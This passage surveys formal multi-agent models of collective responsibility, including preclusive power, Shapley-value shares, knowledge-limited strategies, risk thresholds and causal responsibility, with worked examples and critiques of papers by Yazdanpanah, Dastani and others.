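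Strict responsibility in one step is also close to the later definition of forward-looking responsibility in *Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (Yazdanpanah, Dastani and three co-authors, 2019). That definition drops the number of steps and requires a strategy that keeps every state on every path outside S, including the current state. If the current state is outside S and the agents have perfect information, the same groups satisfy both definitions. The later definition doesn't apply to the furnace, which is inactive from the start.

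### When everyone is needed

Yazdanpanah and Dastani call an outcome *collaborative* in d steps if the set of all agents is the only group responsible at that distance. The furnace's inactivity is collaborative in two steps, since lighting it that quickly takes all three workers.

In such cases, a group's degree is its size divided by the total number of agents. Degrees then add up, as structural degrees do when there is only one responsible group. In the furnace example, three degrees of 1/3 add up to the team's degree of 1.

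At distance 3, where any two workers will do, the three individual degrees add up to 3/2, as they did in the operating room.

### Proposed uses

Yazdanpanah and Dastani present distant responsibility as a tool for managers who must allocate limited resources. They argue for several applications but don't test any of them on a real organisation or implement them in software.

In task allocation, a manager would divide a complex task into subtasks and compute every group's degree of responsibility for each one. Each subtask would go to the group with the highest degree in the fewest steps. Yazdanpanah and Dastani say that this guarantees completion of the whole task if every subtask has a fully responsible group. But the guarantee fails if the chosen groups share members who can't do both jobs. For example, a worker who can light either of two furnaces in four steps can't light both in four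 steps. The guarantee also depends on the groups using their power, and Yazdanpanah and Dastani acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that groups need not do so.

*Multiagent Task Coordination as Task Allocation Plus Task Responsibility* (Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues, 2020) presents a later framework that explicitly covers groups with shared members. Two such groups may receive separate tasks only if their union is a minimal group that can ensure both. The framework also describes tasks in temporal logic, so the task a manager assigns can include a deadline, such as having food ready before the weekend, or ongoing maintenance, such as keeping a place tidy rather than tidying it once.

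For resource allocation, the 2016 proposal ranks groups by their size and the length of their strategies. A manager could also use the model to check a planned allocation. Each agent's available actions would represent the resources it receives, and the manager would check whether every state has a group that is responsible in one step. If so, S can be avoided in one step from any state.

The third application concerns the environmental effects of a product over its whole life, for which producers, intermediate customers and consumers may share responsibility. If a producer and some of its customers have a joint strategy to avoid releasing a certain amount of a hazardous gas, Yazdanpanah and Dastani would call the group responsible for the release and each member partially responsible. Strict responsibility seems more suitable, since the aim is presumably to prevent the release altogether.

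These uses leave open how to choose between a small group that needs many steps and a large group that needs few. Yazdanpanah and Dastani planned to add a cost function that weighs group size against distance, and they expected the right balance to depend on the application.

The furnace example shows how such a function might work. Suppose each worker costs one unit of money per step and each step until the furnace is lit costs the firm c units. One worker then costs 4 + 4c, two cost 6 + 3c and three cost 6 + 2c. One worker is cheapest if c is below 1, and three are cheapest if c is above 1. Two workers are never the cheapest option for lighting the furnace, although two are enough to keep it burning.

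## Dividing responsibility among individuals and later extensions

A manager can use the early degrees unchanged to choose whom to hire, but a court can't use them to divide a fine because they can add up to more than 1. Each of the three people in the operating room has a structural degree of 1/2, so together they would pay one and a half times the fine.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, gives shares with a fixed total. It works here like the Shapley-Shubik index: an agent's share is the fraction of joining orders in which that agent's arrival gives the group the power to prevent S. For n agents, let v(C) be 1 if C contains a responsible group and 0 otherwise. Then agent i's share is

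φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)], over all groups C without i.

The three people in the operating room example can arrive in six orders. The anaesthetist completes a capable team by arriving second or third, which happens in four of the orders, so the anaesthetist's share is 2/3. The surgeon completes the team only by arriving second, right after the anaesthetist, which happens in one order, so the surgeon's share is 1/6. The assistant's share is also 1/6, for the same reason. Unlike the structural degrees, these shares add up to 1 and are largest for the anaesthetist, the one indispensable person.

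The structural degree is still useful for some purposes. If ten members of congress vote independently, each has a share of 1/10, so the two Greens together have 1/5. Their structural degree of 2/5 is more useful to the campaigner because it is the fraction of a blocking group that the Greens supply.

### Strategies limited by knowledge

Yazdanpanah and colleagues adopted Shapley shares in their 2019 paper, which Yazdanpanah and Dastani wrote with Wojciech Jamroga, Natasha Alechina and Brian Logan. They also dropped the assumption that every agent knows the whole system. Their model adds, for each agent, a relation between the states that the agent can't tell apart. A strategy is *uniform* if the agent acts the same way in all such states. There are two definitions:

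- A group is *forward responsible* for S in a state if it is a minimal group with a uniform strategy that keeps the system outside S from that state on.
- A group is *backward responsible* for S if S has occurred and it is a minimal group that had such a strategy in some earlier state of the history.

Preclusive power and minimality carry over from the earlier papers, but strategies may now run over many steps, as in 2016.

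The 2019 definitions don't count steps, so they don't distinguish a group that could have prevented the outcome only at the last moment from one that could have done so much earlier. Yazdanpanah and colleagues leave this distinction to future work and suggest using either the 2016 distance or a measure of how difficult a strategy is.

The backward definition avoids the responsibility paradox because S has occurred, so the empty group can't have been able to prevent it. The shares therefore add up to 1 whenever some group is backward responsible. The 2015 concept of a dictator also carries over, as an agent who is the sole member of the only responsible group and has a share of 1.

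Checking whether a group is backward responsible is Δ₂ᴾ-complete. This means a polynomial-time algorithm with an oracle for NP problems can do it, and it is as hard as any other problem such algorithms can solve.

### The poisoned king

The main example in the 2019 paper has four community leaders, N, E, W and S, visiting a king. N and E carry pills with 1 and 3 grams of poison. W and S carry pills with 3 and 5 grams of theriacal, an antidote. One gram of either substance neutralises one gram of the other, but an excess of 4 grams of either is deadly. N and E have access to the king's wine first, then W and S, and none of them sees what the others do. All four drop their pills in. The king dies, evidently of the antidote, since the 8 grams of theriacal exceed the 4 grams of poison by 4.

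No leader could have prevented this alone. N and S could have prevented it by both holding back, because the other two carry only 3 grams each and their substances are opposing. E and S could have done the same. W and S could have prevented it if W had dropped the pill and S had not. Without S, all three other leaders would have been needed, with E dropping the pill while N and W held back. The responsible groups are therefore NS, ES, WS and NEW.

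S completes a responsible group when it arrives second or third out of four, which happens in half of the orders, so its share is 1/2 and each of the others gets 1/6. The structural degree would be 1/2 for all four, since each belongs to a responsible pair.

Yazdanpanah and colleagues comment that more power brings more responsibility. That is true of S, but N, who has only 1 gram of poison, gets the same share as E, who has 3. The shares depend on which groups an agent can complete, and the quantities of poison matter only because they determine this.

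The example also doesn't show that knowledge matters, because the same four groups would be responsible if W and S could both see the earlier moves. Yazdanpanah and colleagues say that N and W are not a responsible group because they don't know what E does. But if E holds back, S's 5 grams can kill the king even if W sees exactly what is in the cup.

### Two outcomes at once

Yazdanpanah and colleagues propose a property called conditional additivity, which applies when neither of two outcomes includes the other and some group is responsible for each. Under this property, an agent's share of responsibility for "one or the other" is the sum of its shares for the two outcomes. They give the example of a murder and a robbery.

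Agents' shares of responsibility for "murder or robbery" can't be the sums of their shares for the two crimes. The shares for each crime add up to 1, so these sums would total 2, but the shares for "murder or robbery" can't total more than 1. For example, if a guard could have prevented both crimes by locking a door, and nobody else could have prevented either, the guard's share is 1 for the murder, 1 for the robbery and 1 for "murder or robbery".

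The proof relies on the additivity of the Shapley value, which applies when each group's values in two games are added together. A group that can prevent both crimes has a value of 1 in each game, but its value in the game for "murder or robbery" is also 1, not 2. Additivity does hold for money. If the law sets a separate fine for each crime and a court divides each fine according to the corresponding shares, each person owes the sum of the two amounts. The error doesn't affect Yazdanpanah and colleagues' suggestion to divide sanctions according to these shares.

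### Being able and knowing how

Baier, Funke and Majumdar, in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021), also use the Shapley value to divide responsibility. They cite the 2016 and 2019 papers but not the 2015 one. Their model is a game tree that can include chance events. One of their examples has the same two overlapping pairs as the operating room example, and the same shares.

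Their main objection to the 2019 paper is that it requires a strategy to succeed only from the actual state, even if the strategy would fail from other states that the agents can't distinguish from it. For example, someone may have to type a code to stop a bomb without knowing the code. Typing the correct code is a uniform strategy if the person would type the same digits whatever the code was. The 2019 definition therefore counts this person as able to stop the bomb, which defeats much of the purpose of modelling knowledge.

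Baier, Funke and Majumdar illustrate this with an example from the 2019 paper. A traveller is about to cross a desert. Enemy 1 may poison the water in the traveller's canteen, and Enemy 2 may then empty the canteen without knowing whether the water is poisoned. If both act, the traveller dies of thirst and each enemy gets half the responsibility. If only Enemy 2 acts, Enemy 2 gets all of it, even though Enemy 2 did the same thing with the same information in both cases.

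Their own *strategic* notion requires a strategy to work from every state that the group can't tell apart from the actual one, with members pooling what they know. Under this notion, Enemy 2 is not responsible alone in either case, and each enemy gets 1/2 in both. This treats the two cases consistently, but it gives Enemy 1 half of the responsibility even for leaving the water alone.

They also define a *causal* notion, based on whether the group could have changed the outcome with the other agents' strategies held fixed. Here it gives the same shares as the 2019 definition. Those shares seem reasonable as judgments about what made a difference, but not about what Enemy 2 could knowingly have prevented.

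Another of their examples contradicts a theorem from 2019, in which Yazdanpanah and colleagues claim that a group is backward responsible exactly when it was forward responsible in some state of the history. Three accident victims need first aid, and four bystanders arrive one after another, each able to help one victim. At the start, any group of three bystanders is forward responsible for a death. Bystanders 1 and 3 help, 2 and 4 don't, and a victim dies. But once Bystander 1 had helped, 2 and 3 could have saved the other two victims between them. The group of 1, 2 and 3 is therefore not minimal over the whole history, so it isn't backward responsible, even though it was forward responsible at the start. The theorem holds only in the other direction, from backward to forward responsibility.

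Baier, Funke and Majumdar give Bystander 4 a strategic share of 1 because 4 knew that one more helper would save everyone. Their printed definition doesn't quite support this, as it also makes Bystanders 2 and 3 together a responsible group. Under that definition, the shares should be 2/3 for Bystander 4 and 1/6 each for 2 and 3, even though 3 helped.

They prove a different link between the two perspectives. A group is forward responsible exactly when it contains a strategically responsible group for every course of events that ends in the outcome, and no smaller group does. They also show that checking a group's responsibility takes time polynomial in the size of the game tree. The tree can be much larger than a game structure describing the same situation, so this result doesn't make the 2019 problem easy.

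### The authors' later overviews

In *Collective Responsibility in Multiagent Settings* (2021), Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues separate several notions that the earlier papers had treated as one. A group has backward responsibility for an outcome if it could have prevented it, and is blameworthy if it could have done so given what it knew. It is accountable if it failed at an assigned task that it was able to do. It is sanctionable if it is blameworthy for violating a norm that carries a penalty. The backward responsibility defined in 2019 is blameworthiness in these terms.

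This overview cites the 2015 paper but not the 2016 one, and proposes dividing responsibility by either the Shapley value or the Banzhaf index. The two methods can give different shares. When scaled to add up to 1, the Banzhaf index gives the anaesthetist 3/5 and each colleague 1/5. For the poisoned king, both methods give the same shares.

In *Responsibility of AI Systems* (2022), Dastani and Yazdanpanah cite both early papers and present the 2015 degrees as a response to the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of tracing a group's responsibility to its members. This gives the degrees too much credit, since they overlap and so don't divide responsibility among the members.

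Dastani and Yazdanpanah give the example of two self-driving cars approaching a junction where a building hides a pedestrian from one of them. If the car that can see her sends a warning and both drive on, each is half responsible for hitting her. If that car sends no warning and hits her itself, it is solely responsible. They say such models still need to represent what agents prefer and which norms apply to them.

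### Beliefs and the cost of coordination

Meir Friedenberg and Joseph Halpern separately arrived at Shapley shares in the same year as the 2019 paper. Their *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) cites nothing by Yazdanpanah or Dastani and starts from causal models and probabilities instead of preclusive power.

In their example, 100 fishermen share a lake, and all the fish will die if at least ten fishermen overfish. Each expects ten others to overfish anyway, so he does too. Because none of them believes his own choice will make a difference, a measure based on individual choices assigns each of them almost no blame. Any 91 fishermen can save the fish by holding back, so the 2015 definitions give each fisherman a structural degree of 1/91 and a Shapley share of 1/100.

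Those numbers would be the same even if no two fishermen spoke the same language. Friedenberg and Halpern account for the difficulty of coordinating. They compare the actual situation with each alternative the group could have brought about, and multiply the reduction in the probability of the outcome by (N − extra cost)/N, where N sets how much cost matters. The group's blameworthiness is the largest result. Fishermen who could easily have agreed on a limit are very blameworthy as a group, while those who had no way to communicate are hardly blameworthy.

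They then divide the group's degree of blameworthiness using the Shapley value, so the members' shares add up to that degree, which need not be 1. In one of their examples, a seven-member committee fails to pass a bill that every member wanted passed. Based on the beliefs of one member who voted no, the group's degree is about 0.390 and hers is 0.073. If changing her vote had cost her 500 units instead of 2,000, her degree would be 0.120, but the group's would not change.

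Friedenberg and Halpern justify the Shapley value with a theorem by H. P. Young. Young proved that it is the only rule whose shares add up to the group's total, don't depend on the agents' names, and never fall when an agent's contribution to every group stays the same or rises. But one can reject the requirement that the shares add up. Friedenberg and Halpern mention the philosopher D. E. Cooper, who compared collective responsibility to the flavour of a stew, which no ingredient supplies in any definite proportion. If Cooper is right, the 2019 shares are open to the same objection.

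### Probability and risk

In the 2015 model, the president's functional degree did not depend on how likely Congress was to approve the war. Mu and Oren (2024), in *Measuring Responsibility in Multi-Agent Systems*, offer measures that can take such probabilities into account. They cite the 2019 paper but neither of the early ones, and build mainly on definitions by Parker, Grandi and Lorini, which distinguish between making an outcome unavoidable, failing to avoid it and contributing to it.

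For each kind of responsibility, Mu and Oren compare the courses of events in which the agent is responsible with all those that lead to the outcome, or that avoid it. They compare the two sets by size, by total probability, or by entropy, which reflects how quickly the number of courses of events grows over time. In one example, two players make matching choices in each of t rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, and the entropy measure of one player's contribution is 1/(2t). This measure falls more slowly than the probability measure as t grows, which Mu and Oren find more intuitive.

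Maksim Gladyshev, Natasha Alechina, Dastani and Dragan Doder take a different approach to probability in *Group Responsibility for Exceeding Risk Threshold* (2023). The earlier definitions require a group to be able to prevent an outcome, and the backward-looking ones also require the outcome to have happened. The 2023 paper drops the second requirement, so a group can be responsible for an unacceptably high probability of harm even if no harm follows.

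A fixed threshold is hard to choose, and the law on endangerment usually doesn't specify one. In *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks*, Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2026) therefore add two alternatives: responsibility for not minimising a risk and responsibility for increasing it. They apply these to a medical adviser choosing a treatment for a patient who may die, and to a self-driving car that may have an accident.

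| Choice | Risk before | Risk after | Responsible for not minimising? | Responsible for increasing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 60% | 55% | Yes | No |
| Treatment B | 60% | 30% | Yes | No |
| Treatment C | 60% | 10% | No | No |
| Car speeds up | 0.001% | 0.005% | Yes | Yes |
| Car keeps its speed | 0.001% | 0.001% | Yes | No |
| Car stops | 0.001% | 0% | No | No |

Under the older definitions, the adviser is never responsible for the patient's death, because no treatment is certain to prevent it. The car is responsible for any accident it has while keeping its speed, because it could have stopped. A duty to minimise risk would forbid ordinary driving, and a duty not to increase risk would excuse an adviser who picks Treatment A, so neither alternative suits both cases. Gladyshev and colleagues accept that different settings need different definitions, and consider their main contribution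 to be the logic for expressing them.

Their definitions also deal with the unknown code. Every member of the group must know that the group's joint action would keep the risk down, so a lucky guess doesn't count as an ability. They consider pooled knowledge, which Baier, Funke and Majumdar use, too weak a basis for blame. The definitions cover one step. One can extend them to any fixed number of steps, but the logic can't express that a group had the power at some unspecified time in the past.

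### Joining power and causation

*Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures* (Karimian, Khan and Lespérance, 2026) includes causation, which the early papers left out. It cites the 2013 and 2019 papers as examples of work on strategic responsibility.

In their example of an attempted murder, two killers each put half a lethal dose in a drink, a waiter serves it and a guard fails to intervene. A group is causally responsible if all its members made moves that belong to the same minimal chain of causes. It is passively responsible if it could have avoided the outcome, given what everyone else did. This is a weaker requirement than preclusive power, which is the ability to prevent the outcome whatever the others do.

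The killers are responsible in both senses, which Karimian and colleagues define as combined responsibility. The waiter is responsible only causally, because one of the killers would otherwise have served the drink. The guard, who had the power to stop the attempt but did nothing to bring it about, is responsible only passively.

The combined definition doesn't require the group to be minimal. The two killers could have avoided the outcome, so the killers and the waiter together could have too, and all three made moves in the same causal chain. The three therefore have combined responsibility as a group, although the waiter alone does not. Karimian and colleagues note that passive responsibility extends to larger groups in this way, and recommend looking at the minimal ones. If the definition required minimality, each killer would qualify alone, since half a dose is not enough to kill, and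 the waiter would not belong to any group with combined responsibility.
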